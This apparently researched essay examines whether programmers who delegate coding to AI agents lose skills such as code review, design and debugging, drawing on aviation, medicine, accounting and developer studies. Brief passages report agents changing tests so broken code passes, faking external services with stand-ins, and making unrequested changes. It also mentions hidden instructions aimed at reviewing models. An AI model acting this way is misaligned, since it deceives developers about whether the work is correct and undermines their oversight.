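Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the result. Yuichi Mori, one of Budzyń's co-authors, said in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (June 2026) that more studies were needed to confirm the effect. A study by Okumura and colleagues offers some evidence against deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls it "a reassuring signal" about computer-assisted colonoscopy.

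### Accountants

The pilots and doctors in these studies lost their tools for a few hours or a day, but a group of accountants in Finland lost theirs permanently. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with staff at a firm of almost 1,000 people. The interviews were about automation in general, but several accountants said they were struggling to do a task that software used to do for them.

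The task was to record how a client's buildings, vehicles and machines lose value over time. Finnish companies may record one amount of depreciation in their accounts and a different amount for tax. If nobody keeps track of the difference, it accumulates over the years until the figures no longer match and the cause is hard to find. The software calculated the depreciation and tracked the difference from a few details about each item, and it filled in the tax form.

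In 2015, managers moved everyone to a single accounting system and dropped the specialised software, without realising how much it did. The accountants asked for some of its features in the new system, but they couldn't give a full list because they didn't know what the old software did. Months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask why the figures didn't match. Nobody had been allocating the differences in depreciation, and one accountant said they hadn't even known it had to be done.

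The firm's failure had several causes. One experienced accountant had done the work by hand before the software arrived and had forgotten how, which is atrophy. Another had joined later and never learned to do it. The staff also didn't know what their software did, much as the programmer at the online shop didn't know the payment module her agent had written. If an agent always adds a check that stops a payment from going through twice, a programmer who has never noticed the check won't know to write one herself.

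Rinta-Kahila expects that the failure to learn will matter for programmers too. He told Scientific American that future programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well if they lack hands-on experience.

Rinta-Kahila (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, used 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at the same firm, to work out how the loss had happened. The explanation is a circle in which each step makes the next one more likely:

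1. The task is slow and tedious. Accountants can make it easier by getting better at it, which takes a long time, or by handing it to the software, which helps at once.
2. They hand it over, and the software almost never makes a mistake. They begin to assume that all is well.
3. They stop following what the software does, lose interest in training and send its reports to the tax agency without checking them. One accountant recalled tuning out in training sessions because the software would take care of any new rules.
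4. Their skill declines, but nobody notices because nobody needs it.
5. Doing the task by hand would now be harder than before, so they have even more reason to leave it to the software.

A second circle involved the firm's managers. The software saved time and caused no visible problems, so they saw little reason to insist on training. They made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and only encouraged the others to attend courses. That accountant left soon after the firm dropped the software, taking much of the remaining knowledge.

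The circle is plausible, but Rinta-Kahila did not measure its steps. Nobody tested the accountants, only four of those interviewed had experienced the loss themselves, and they were describing events from memory. The two papers also give different figures for how long the firm had used the software, more than a decade in the first and seven years (2008 to 2015) in the second.

The accountants regained their skills by doing the work themselves. They opened old client records in the discontinued software and rebuilt its calculations in Excel to see how they worked. They read the software's manual and the tax rules, consulted colleagues in other departments and solved example cases together in workshops. The firm made outside training compulsory, had the staff write their own manuals and paid the software's maker to help with the hardest cases. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving,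 and one accountant said she no longer had to look things up all the time.

That was roughly two years after the change, which seems slow for relearning an old skill, but some of them were learning the task for the first time, and they were also trying to work out what years of automated calculations had contained.

The firm later tried to re-automate some of the repetitive parts of the task while expecting the accountants to understand the whole task. In a later article, *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, Rinta-Kahila (2024) reported that the accounting manager still considered the old software highly beneficial and blamed his team's complacency.

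### How closely does programming resemble these jobs?

The pilots' difficulties with diagnosing faults and keeping track of a plan are more relevant to programmers than their hand-flying, which held up. Programmers do much the same kind of thinking when they debug a system or divide up a project. The hand-flying result does not show that programmers will keep their ability to write code by hand, because steering an aircraft is a physical skill that the pilots had practised until it was automatic, while writing a function requires constant decisions and exact recall.

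The conditions of work differ as well.

| | Pilots | Endoscopists | Accountants | Programmers who use agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work without the tool | Some hand-flying, but no navigation by beacon | Nearly half of procedures after the tool arrived | Almost none for this task | From regular practice to none |
| Cost of a short delay | Possibly a crash | Small before a procedure, larger during one | Usually small | Usually small, but large in an outage |
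| Time until an error shows | Often seconds | Sometimes years, if ever | Months | Seconds for a crash, months for a poor design |
| Required practice | Yes, by regulators and airlines | Only through the trial's tool-off days | None until the software had gone | Rarely any |

A programmer who delegates everything most resembles the accountants, who went years hardly using their skills and had no one to make them practise. The main difference is that the accounting software hardly ever made a mistake, which is why its users stopped checking it. Coding assistants make mistakes often enough to give programmers a reason to check their output. If Rinta-Kahila's explanation is right, this protection against skill loss will weaken as assistants improve.

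Programmers also get faster feedback than accountants or endoscopists, since they find out at once when a program doesn't run. But a coding agent usually fixes the failure before the programmer sees it, so the programmer may never learn that it happened.

The same amount of forgetting should do less harm in most programming than in a cockpit. A pilot who hears a stall warning has to respond within seconds, so a skill that would come back after ten minutes is no use to him. Outside an outage, a programmer can usually spend those ten minutes reading the documentation.

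Aviation is the only one of these occupations where regulators had long required people to keep their skills current, but the requirements left gaps. Pilots could meet them without practising navigation by beacon, and their training in unusual instrument readings didn't help them with faults they hadn't seen before. Programmers whose only test is a set of puzzles when they apply for a job have even weaker checks on their skills.

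## Can a programmer who has stopped writing code still check it?

A programmer who lets an agent write her code is usually still responsible for it, so she has to decide whether it is good enough to ship. Some people fear that delegation will slowly make her worse at deciding. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Somebody has to check the code that assistants write.
2. Checking code draws on skills that people build and maintain by writing and debugging it.
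3. Programmers who delegate get less practice at writing and debugging.
4. So delegation gradually weakens the check on delegated work.

Programmers who delegate probably get less practice writing code, and in the survey by Mali and colleagues, experienced programmers reported the biggest differences between working with AI and without it. It is less certain that checking code depends on writing it, or that a person has to do the checking.

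### Watching a machine do one's old job

Bainbridge made this argument about operators of automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before coding assistants existed. Engineers automate whatever they can, leaving the operator to watch the machinery and take over when something goes wrong. After a long time spent only watching, an expert operator may be a beginner again, and he has to take over when the plant is running abnormally and controlling it takes more skill than usual.

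Bainbridge applied the same reasoning to diagnosis and planning. People recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop a working knowledge of a plant only by trying things and seeing what happens. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Her final irony was that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

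Code is easier to supervise than an industrial plant in that a programmer can reread it, run it or come back to it tomorrow. A plant operator has to keep watching, and Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. But a computer may also make decisions faster, and weigh more factors, than an operator can follow, and then the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A programmer who has to approve 2,000 lines from an agent in a morning is in a similar position. Bainbridge also doubted that making operators keep a log would hold their attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing them. Requiring someone to approve every pull request has the same weakness, because a reviewer can approve code without taking it in.

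Anthropic (2025) gave the problem a newer name, the "paradox of supervision", in a study of its own staff. People need coding skills to supervise Claude, and heavy use of Claude may erode those skills. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One interviewee worried less about losing the ability to do the work alone than about losing the ability to use AI safely. A senior engineer said they used AI mainly when they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned by doing software engineering "the hard way".

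Another engineer was sure that their skills were atrophying but expected them to come back if needed. That is a reasonable hope for writing code, because people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, and a programmer who can't write a function notices at once. But a reviewer who misses a fault doesn't know she missed it, so she has no reason to start relearning. It is unknown whether this has happened at Anthropic, because the study did not test how well employees reviewed code. It collected opinions from employees who were not anonymous and were discussing their employer's product.

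### Does checking depend on writing?

Ekrem (2026) argues by analogy in *If you stop writing code, you also get worse at reviewing it*. He says that a guitarist who stopped playing and only told others what to play would not keep improving, and that an author who only commented on other people's prose would become a worse writer. Both claims are plausible, but they concern skill at playing and writing rather than at judging other people's work. A guitarist who no longer plays may still hear a wrong note, and a good editor need not have written a novel. Ekrem gives no data on reviewing. He is more persuasive when he doubts that programmers who say they review all of Claude's code read even half of it.

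Karpathy takes the opposite view, that a programmer can stay good at reviewing code after losing the ability to write it. Some evidence supports treating these as separate skills. In *Read Less, Steer More*, ezyang (2026) describes coaching junior programmers who found that working with agents required much more code reading than their old way of working, and adds that moving from mostly writing code to reviewing it full-time was hard even before AI. Practice at writing code is therefore not enough to make someone a good reviewer, but it may still be necessary.

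Giving up writing code probably affects a programmer's ability to catch some faults more than others. Suppose an agent writes a function that charges a customer's card. If the function adds the tax twice, a reviewer can find the mistake by reading carefully, which she practises in every review. If the function never checks whether an earlier attempt to charge the card went through, she has to think of the missing step without a prompt, and she is more likely to do so if she has once had to trace duplicate charges. Unprompted recall suffers first from disuse, so a reviewer who no longer writes or debugs code might keep catching wrong lines long after she has begun to overlook missing ones.

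The Trio experiment by Shen and Tamkin offers some indirect support, because working without the assistant helped participants most with debugging and least with reading code. But the experiment tested learning, and answering a quiz is easier than reviewing a colleague's 40-file change.

### Who finds the faults?

Besides the code that participants had written or generated, Oertel and colleagues gave each of them a program they had never seen. Participants read a description of what it should do, then looked for five planted errors, such as a minus sign in place of a plus or a limit that was off by one. On average, they found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written by hand, 80% in code they had produced with the assistant, and 66.9% in the unseen code. An engineer who approves an agent's work without following it is closest to the position of someone checking unseen code, so she would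 be at a disadvantage even with her general skills intact.

General skill also mattered, as it may have among the students Balepur and colleagues studied. Participants who rated themselves as more proficient programmers found more errors. Those with more years of professional experience found slightly fewer, but with only 35 participants, the result for experience may be due to chance.

Earlier research on code review suggests the same thing but does not settle the question. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) cites a finding by Thongtanunam and colleagues that parts of a system were more likely to have defects if their reviewers lacked expertise in both writing and reviewing code. Isolating the effect of writing would require reviewers who had reviewed a lot of code but written little, and they were rare until recently. Teams may also give their least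 experienced reviewers the parts that nobody else wants, so the reviewers' inexperience may not be what caused the defects.

*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) found that reviewers with greater working memory were better at finding defects spread across several places, and that people reviewed large, complex changes less well. It was less certain about programming experience, which it concluded "might" influence how reviewers direct their attention. Delegating work to a language model is unlikely to reduce a programmer's working memory, but it tends to make changes larger.

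A reviewer's judgement can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to skill. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 software engineers at Microsoft each review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether the author appeared to be junior or very senior, and to have used AI or not. Engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior had written it. The AI label changed neither their ratings nor the number of comments they left, so it apparently did not make them more suspicious. Some engineers left no comments on code with planted bugs, and partway through the study the researchers began to require at least one. The study analysed ratings and comment counts, which do not show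 who found the bugs.

Programming experience seems to have more effect on whether people trust an assistant than on how they check its code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) studied scientists who write code for their research. More than half said they checked generated code by running it, and checking methods varied little with programming experience. Scientists with less than about four years of experience tended to trust the AI more than themselves, while more experienced scientists tended to trust their own judgment more.

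None of these studies followed people who had stopped writing code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of how AI-written changes affect reviewers' skills. In a direct test, programmers who have long delegated their coding and similar colleagues who still write code by hand would look for planted faults, including missing steps, in unfamiliar code.

### Too much code to read

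Programmers may stop checking code well before they lose the ability to check it. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that at Meta the amount of code in each change submitted by a person rose 106% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose 51%. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now submits about three times as much code (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). In some large groups, thousands of changes are waiting for review. Baltes and colleagues quote a forum poster who described a team with six reviewers and 30 pull requests a day.

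Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3% among 22,000 developers whom the vendor Faros AI tracked as their teams adopted more AI. Those teams also merged many more pull requests in total, so the unreviewed share may not have grown. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based partly on interviews with developers, found that AI can clear up minor problems and free reviewers to consider larger questions, but that it also adds to their workload and leads to shallow reviews.

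A programmer with all the necessary skill may still check code badly if she is only approving someone else's work. In *Why write code in 2026*, Turnbull (2026) says that agents write the vast majority of his code but that he still writes some himself. When he only reads and approves code, he struggles to pay attention, feels less ownership, and lets poor code through. Such lapses of attention could begin in a programmer's first week with an agent.

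### Could something else do the checking?

Tests can already do much of the checking. A test runs the program on a chosen case and compares the result with the right answer, the same way every time. But someone has to choose the cases and know the right answers. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding. In posts from 2025 that Baltes and colleagues analysed, developers described an agent that changed tests so that broken code would pass, and another that invented external services and then wrote stand-ins for them, which made the program appear to work.

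A formal proof covers more than any set of tests because it establishes that a program meets its specification in every case the specification covers. A computer can check the proof, so nobody has to trust its author. The remaining risk is that the specification is wrong. For example, a programmer who wants to stop a shop from charging customers twice might specify that no card may pay for identical items within an hour. A program could be proved to meet that specification and still reject a customer who deliberately orders a second pair of the same shoes five minutes after the first. An agent can also draft the specification, which may be much shorter than the code, but a person still has to recognise whether it describes what the shop wants.

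Language models can also review code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection. The paper also considers the main objections. A person who is unsure about a change will usually say so, whereas a model may silently approve it. A reviewing model may also share blind spots with the model that wrote the code if both come from the same family. For security, the paper recommends adding specialised models and cites reports that the latest ones outperform traditional scanning tools. It offers no complete defence against attackers who hide instructions to the reviewing model in the code.

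Models can also help people review code, though results so far are mixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers worked with reviews written by a model. The developers found more of the minor problems but did not find more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. Models improve quickly, so this may not hold for the latest ones.

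Two well-known engineers would have people review less of the code. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, withdraws his earlier advice to review every line but wants a person to own the decision to ship each change. Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, proposes in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026) that teams discuss designs before building them, automate routine checks, and have experienced people inspect only risky changes, such as those that cross a security boundary. This approach would suit teams with few skilled reviewers. But somebody has to recognise which changes are risky, and Laycock thinks engineers will have to work harder to understand their systems as agents write more of the code.

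#### The manager's example

Managers have always overseen work they couldn't do themselves by setting goals, looking at results, asking questions and arranging independent checks. A chief executive who cannot program can run a good software company. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some evidence that this carries over to agents. The company had a model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, infer each user's occupation and judge whether the session had succeeded. A success counted as "verified" only if there was also firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. Among sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Managers did slightly better than the software group, perhaps because they are more likely to tell the agent when they have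 what they asked for.

This measure cannot detect a fault that the user and the tests both missed. If a manager thanks Claude for a payment form with a security hole, the session counts as a success.

Knowledge of the task made more difference than occupation. Users whom the model rated as novices at their task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those it rated as intermediate or better. One of Anthropic's examples of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can tell Claude which rules a script must enforce, and who catches the month-end case that the script gets wrong. She can check the script because she knows what the right numbers look like. For an engineering task, such as building a database that must survive a power cut, an engineer is the person who knows what a correct result looks like.

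Managers who used to program may lose the knowledge they need to check code. Herrington's *You Used to Know Good Code* describes leaders who had been away from code so long that they could not tell a sound pattern from a generated one. Terrible Software's *Why I Still Write Code as an Engineering Manager* (2026) describes a manager who keeps coding partly to avoid calling something "just a button" when it takes a full day. These are two people's impressions, but they suggest that some experienced managers do not expect their judgement to last without practice.

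#### Fewer errors to catch

Better models may make this worry obsolete. Few programmers read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs, and nobody considers them negligent. Some of Anthropic's staff likewise compared using agents to earlier moves to higher-level programming languages, though one pointed out that most engineers lost their deep understanding of computer memory as a result of those moves. If an agent makes fewer mistakes than its reviewer would, reading every line is a poor use of the reviewer's time.

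Agents are only partly like compilers. A compiler translates a program whose meaning is already exact, while an agent has to interpret a request in ordinary language, and even a perfect programmer can misread a vague request. Better models should make fewer coding mistakes, but somebody will still have to notice when the request was wrong or incomplete.

The number of errors also depends on how much code people produce. At Meta's rate of growth, the error rate per line would have to fall by about two-thirds in a year to keep the number of errors per developer constant. A lower error rate would also give reviewers less practice at finding errors. Someone who reviews ten changes a day comes across about one faulty change a day if one in ten is faulty, but only about one every ten working weeks if one in 500 is. Bainbridge warned that operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has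 worked well for a long time. Fewer errors would still usually leave users better off, even if reviewers missed a larger share of them, except in software where a single fault can be catastrophic.

### Where will future checkers come from?

Most senior engineers learned to program before they had AI assistants. A startup founder, one of the senior engineers Yu and Moon interviewed, said that long experience lets his generation judge whether an AI's output is right, and that the next generation will not be able to. "Therefore, we are fine," he said. Bainbridge had the same worry about the next generation of plant operators.

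Yu and Moon held their interviews in March 2026, for about 50 minutes each, and sorted the answers into themes. The seniors had at least six years in the industry, and the juniors had taken university courses both before and after ChatGPT became common.

The founder had let many junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 and said that this had not affected output. He doubted that a junior could do anything better than a Claude subscription. Yet he had started his own career with the routine coding and debugging that his company now gives to AI. A senior at a large company disagreed and said that juniors there did much the same work as before, with AI added. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may protect such work, but they are comparing one startup with one large firm. Another senior's team starts newcomers with a tiny correction, such as a missing full stop, which they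 take all the way to the live product. The team then gives them increasingly open problems without telling them how to solve them.

All eight juniors said they could now get good results without struggling. One had earned the same grade in two similar courses but felt he had learned far more in the one where he couldn't rely on ChatGPT. The courses covered different material and he was judging his own learning, so Yu and Moon are generous to consider this nearly a controlled comparison. He had tried to do his assignments alone, but grades were relative and classmates who used ChatGPT were getting almost perfect marks, so he gave in and used it too.

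People in both groups said that juniors no longer learn what not to do, because they see only good examples. Reviewers need this knowledge. But the juniors had not yet started their careers, so the study cannot show whether they will learn it at work, and nobody tested how well they could find faults.

New programmers may also find it harder to get a first job. Yu and Moon report, citing Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), that entry-level postings at the 15 largest American technology firms fell by 25% between 2023 and 2024. In South Korea, postings in information technology fell by 43% over the same period, and only 4.4% of those postings were for entry-level jobs. Programmer employment in the United States fell by 27.5% between 2023 and 2025, although that figure includes programmers at every level.

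AI cannot be the only cause of weak entry-level hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that entry-level jobs exposed to AI had begun to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, when central banks were raising interest rates and firms were cutting back after the pandemic. In South Korea, firms also tend to put the burden of a downturn on newcomers because they struggle to cut the pay of existing staff. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would have to compare junior with senior hiring in the same firms, and firms that adopted AI early with similar firms that did not. Yu and Moon cite Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's analysis of American résumés and job advertisements as evidence that AI adoption moves work away from entry-level staff. These figures all predate the rapid spread of coding agents in 2026, so they are a poor guide to hiring now.

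If a shortage of skilled checkers develops, employers will notice it late. Yu and Moon count programmers as senior after six years in the industry, so a junior who found no job in 2024 would have become a senior in 2030. A company that trains juniors pays for it now and may lose them to a competitor before they are useful as reviewers, so each company has a reason to leave the training to others.

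## Which skills do programmers let go, and which do they keep?

Programmers usually stop practising a skill without deciding to, after months of handing the tasks that use it to a model. In Anthropic's study of its own staff, engineers and researchers described in unusual detail how they choose which tasks to delegate.

Staff tended to hand over work that was self-contained, repetitive, easy to check, or unlikely to be kept, such as throwaway research code. They also handed over simple work in areas they didn't know. One person said that Claude made up for their having little experience with Linux or Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code. Staff also handed over work because it was boring. On average, they estimated that 44% of the work they did with Claude was tasks they would not have enjoyed.

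The engineers most consistently kept high-level thinking and the design decisions that depended on "taste" or on knowing the organisation. One engineer kept the design and delegated everything else possible, "from new feature development to debugging". Others kept tasks for practical reasons. One didn't use Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes, and another did some tasks alone because explaining the team's code to Claude would have taken too long.

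More staff used Claude daily for debugging (55%) than for any other task, followed by understanding existing code (42%). Reviewers need both skills, and debugging skill probably fades fairly fast. But people can use Claude for a task without handing it over completely. More than half of the staff said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, though they may have interpreted that phrase differently.

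Programmers disagreed about whether they were getting rusty and whether it mattered. One said they had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. Another thought that they still had to think problems through when using AI, and that it had sped up their learning. A third was failing to learn new tools rather than forgetting old knowledge. This programmer used to explore every setting of a new tool and could then recall them in conversation, but now has to ask the AI. A fourth objected to the word "rusty" because it implies that programmers will one day go back to working as they did before.

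Anthropic recruited 68 of the 132 people through posts in staff chat channels and the other 64 by messaging 207 employees directly. It then interviewed the first 53 who responded. People with strong opinions about Claude were probably quicker to reply, so the study is a better guide to the range of views than to how common each is. Anthropic says the findings probably don't apply to other organisations.

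### A moving boundary

Anthropic's staff called the line between what they kept and what they delegated a "moving target", and their usage records support this. In the 200,000 internal Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed from February and August 2025, the share that involved designing or planning code rose from 1.0% to 9.9%, and the share that involved building new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%. People also supervised less closely, sending an average of 6.2 messages per session in February and 4.1 in August.

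These are shares of Claude's work, so they don't show that staff did less planning themselves. Staff may have planned as much as before and asked Claude for a second opinion. But they estimated that they used Claude for 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, so they almost certainly did more planning with it.

One engineer compared the change to using Google Maps, at first only for unknown routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and eventually for the daily commute. The engineer had begun by asking Claude for code in SQL, an unfamiliar database language, while still writing Python by hand. Reliance can grow this way without the person ever deciding that they can do without the skill.

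*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents working interactively with Anthropic's staff ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Hiring managers had begun to give more weight to autonomy and judgement, relative to technical expertise and implementation. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) reports that agents waiting for a person caused 80% of the delays in Claude sessions.

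Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, connects these findings to an idea from safety research in the 1980s that automation gives people different work, not just less of it. He also points out that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An engineer who spends the day answering agents' questions may be practising a skill closer to managing a queue than to designing software.

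### What professional developers controlled in 2025

Experienced developers kept control of design in 2025. Between August and October, Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 of them work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99 for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025). Of the 13, 11 were doing more than debugging, and all 11 controlled the design. Eight wrote their own plans, two revised a plan the agent had drafted, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. Two of the plans had about 70 steps, but the developers using them never let an agent carry out more than six at once.

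The programmers who knew the subject well read the agent's code more closely. Nine people working within their own expertise reviewed every change. Three people working on unfamiliar subjects let the agent lead and did not always read its code, though they watched its decisions and checked whether the program worked. Programmers who delegate mainly in areas they don't know are therefore the least likely to learn about them.

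Huang and colleagues also counted how many survey respondents described agents as suitable or unsuitable for particular tasks.

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate (standard code that every project repeats) | 25 | 0 |
| Documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Simple debugging | 12 | 3 |
| Debugging in general | 12 | 8 |
| Understanding a project's architecture | 6 | 7 |
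| High-level planning and design | 13 | 23 |
| Working with existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Business logic and specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

The researchers recruited these people through AI-related projects on GitHub, and only 6% of those they emailed replied, so the respondents were probably keener on agents than most developers. Even these respondents mostly refused to hand over design.

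But the counts record what people thought agents did well, not which skills people wanted to keep. Respondents kept business logic for themselves because agents got it wrong, and that reason disappears once agents get it right, whether or not the skill is still worth having. Respondents were happy to hand over tests, although writing them involves thinking of awkward cases, such as 29 February, without a prompt, and disuse damages that sort of recall first.

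The evidence from 2026 suggests that programmers keep looser control over their work when they use AI. In the summer survey by Mali and colleagues, respondents rated their control over design more than a point lower with AI than without it. When Jahan and colleagues asked developers in Bangladesh for examples of AI improving their software, 18 of the 118 who answered mentioned help with architecture and 14 mentioned planning. One interviewee described a rushed project in which the team had left implementation decisions to the AI, which produced needless checks and repeated calls to other services. Another generated about 65,000 lines in five days and had not opened every file after two weeks of reviewing.

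This doesn't show that the same kind of developer became less careful within a year. The two groups worked in different places and on different projects, and people take more care when a researcher is watching. Nearly 90% of Jahan and colleagues' respondents also said they regularly verified generated code. Still, the title of the 2025 study describes professional practice at a time when, according to one respondent, models had only just become good at larger tasks.

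### The choices, skill by skill

#### Syntax and boilerplate

Programmers give up these skills most easily, and Karpathy and Malouf have both described the result. In CACM's *The Last Solo Programmers*, the computer scientist Carlos Baquero finds a small loss even here. Someone who types the opening line of a C program by hand may notice that the program doesn't need any inputs and shorten the line, while a tool that fills it in automatically will include them every time. He thinks typing taught programmers to be frugal. That may be true, but a programmer can also learn to delete what she doesn't need.

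Baquero would let AI do work that doesn't interfere with planning and thought. He compares this to a carpenter who works out the dimensions of a table's pieces himself and uses a power saw only to cut them.

#### Design and decomposition

Addy Osmani, the engineer who withdrew his advice to review every line of code, makes a similar distinction. In *Cognitive Surrender*, he describes healthy delegation as handing over the "how" and keeping the "what". This is harder to apply than it sounds, because the same decision can be the "what" for one person and the "how" for another. For a shop's owner, letting customers pay in instalments is the "what" and the payment schedule is part of the "how", but the schedule is the "what" for the programmer who has to build it. A programmer could move up one level at a time, keeping the "what" at every stage, until she no longer made any technical decisions.

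Programmers are already starting to let go of decomposition, the skill of breaking a problem into smaller parts. Three of the developers Huang and colleagues observed broke complex tasks into steps for their agents. But a survey respondent said that this had been necessary a few months earlier and that newer models handled larger tasks surprisingly well. If programmers split up problems mainly because agents can't handle them whole, they will do it less as agents improve.

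#### Debugging

Programmers often compromise by giving agents the easy bugs and fixing the hard ones themselves. One Anthropic engineer sends throwaway debugging straight to Claude but handles anything conceptually difficult personally. Two developers in the study by Huang and colleagues refused to "waste time" with agents on errors that involved the whole system.

The compromise uses the engineer's time well this week, but it may not work over several years, because people learn to solve hard problems partly by solving easy ones. Another member of Anthropic's staff worried that Claude lets people skip the easy cases and leaves them struggling with the complicated ones. An engineer who has spent 15 years fixing easy faults can safely skip more of them than someone in her second year.

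#### Code reading and system knowledge

Programmers who keep these skills often do so by necessity. The Anthropic engineer who found it too slow to explain the team's code to Claude did the work by hand, and so kept that knowledge without setting out to. An agent that can read the team's messages, documents and past changes doesn't need the explanation, which removes the reason to do the work by hand.

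Programmers can quickly lose their knowledge of how code works once they stop writing it themselves. Jahan and colleagues interviewed 20 people, 16 of whom reported trouble working out why AI-generated code had been written as it was. A survey respondent said that after an AI added functions nobody had requested, "we lost the implementation knowledge".

Osmani, who works on Claude Code and often runs several agents at once, returned to the subject in November 2026. TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'* quotes him as writing that nothing in his daily work now forces him to think critically, and that unused skills will disappear "probably faster than you might guess". *Anthropic工程师警告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises how he thinks this happens. Someone reads an agent's first report carefully, skims the second and checks only the outline of the third.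 At first she still takes responsibility for the result, then she builds on it without checking, and eventually she treats the agent's opinion as her own. Osmani believes better models speed this up because they make fewer obvious mistakes.

He offers no measurements, and research on forgetting gives some reason to doubt his claim of "faster than you might guess", at least for someone with decades of practice. He also describes mostly a change in attention, like that of the endoscopists who may have looked less carefully when their tool was off. A programmer who has stopped reading reports could start again tomorrow, if she notices that she has stopped.

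### The case for letting go

Programmers have abandoned skills before and seldom regretted it. The first programmers set physical switches or wrote assembly language, which spells out individual instructions for the processor, and they tracked by hand which parts of memory a program was using. Compilers and automatic memory management took over this work, and most programmers today would need a good deal of study to do either job. An Anthropic engineer was glad to have learned how to build basic data structures that modern languages now supply, but said that doing so no longer mattered much.

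Other trades have lost skills too. Baquero describes the comptometer, a mechanical calculator that let trained operators press several keys at once and add up a list faster than anyone can on a modern numeric keypad. In the 1920s, schools trained more than 20,000 operators a year. That skill is now gone, and shops scan barcodes instead.

A sum has one right answer, so it made no difference to a customer whether a comptometer or a scanner produced it. A compiled program likewise has one correct meaning, which the language's definition determines.

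A prompt leaves decisions open. One of the people Jahan and colleagues interviewed had an agent build subscription tiers for a product, and it did so without asking what each tier should contain or what customers should get for free. These were business decisions, so no definition could show that the agent had made a mistake. All 20 interviewees had seen AI make changes they hadn't asked for, and 11 said that it sometimes guessed at unclear requirements instead of asking. Better agents may ask more often, but then somebody has to know enough about the product and its design to answer.

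Programmers who moved from assembly to higher-level languages lost one skill, but they still wrote programs, debugged them and split large problems into small ones. An agent can take over all of this work. The comparison with compilers is therefore a good argument for letting go of syntax, boilerplate and chart code, but a weak one for letting go of design.

Baquero also warns that skills often vanish before the systems that depend on them. Most programmers were right not to learn Cobol, an old business language, but plenty of Cobol software is still running and somebody has to maintain it. The same has been true of assembly, which a minority of specialists still write. The profession may still need a few people to keep a skill that most programmers can safely drop.

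#### Can they get it back?

The evidence on relearning savings supports the Anthropic engineer who was sure of losing skills but unworried because they "could come back". Faster relearning helps most when a programmer knows in advance that she will need the skill. Someone about to change jobs can spend a month practising by hand, but a payment system can fail without warning. The Finnish accountants did recover their skills, but it took about two years, and clients were complaining for some of that time.

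#### Will they ever need it?

The engineer who objected to the word "rusty" is probably right that the trade will not return to unaided coding, since nine in ten professional developers use agents every week. But programmers can still need unaided skills during an outage, such as the hour-long one in September 2026, and in interviews, such as those David Barajas sat over several months, none of which allowed AI. They also need them for the everyday work of checking what agents produce, where the paradox of supervision applies.

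A programmer is unlikely to lose access to every language model at once, and the chance may be shrinking. When one company's service fails, she can often switch to another's or to a model that runs on her own machine. She has no model to use if her employer permits neither, or if the same network fault has cut off everything. The likelihood of this depends on where she works and greatly affects which skills she should keep.

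### Will judgement stay human?

Many people who are content to let coding skills go expect that programmers will still need judgement. In his talk *The engineer of the future* (2026), Osmani argued that agents can produce code, tests and records of their work, but that people remain responsible for understanding systems and deciding what to release. Anthropic's hiring managers seem to be working on a similar assumption. If they are right, programmers should spend their practice time on judgement and let their other skills go.

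But people already share some of this judgement with models. One developer whom Huang and colleagues observed had asked an agent to challenge and double-check a proposal. In their survey, 11 respondents considered agents suitable for brainstorming and five did not. No respondent said agents could replace human decisions, but their answers were based on the models of 2025.

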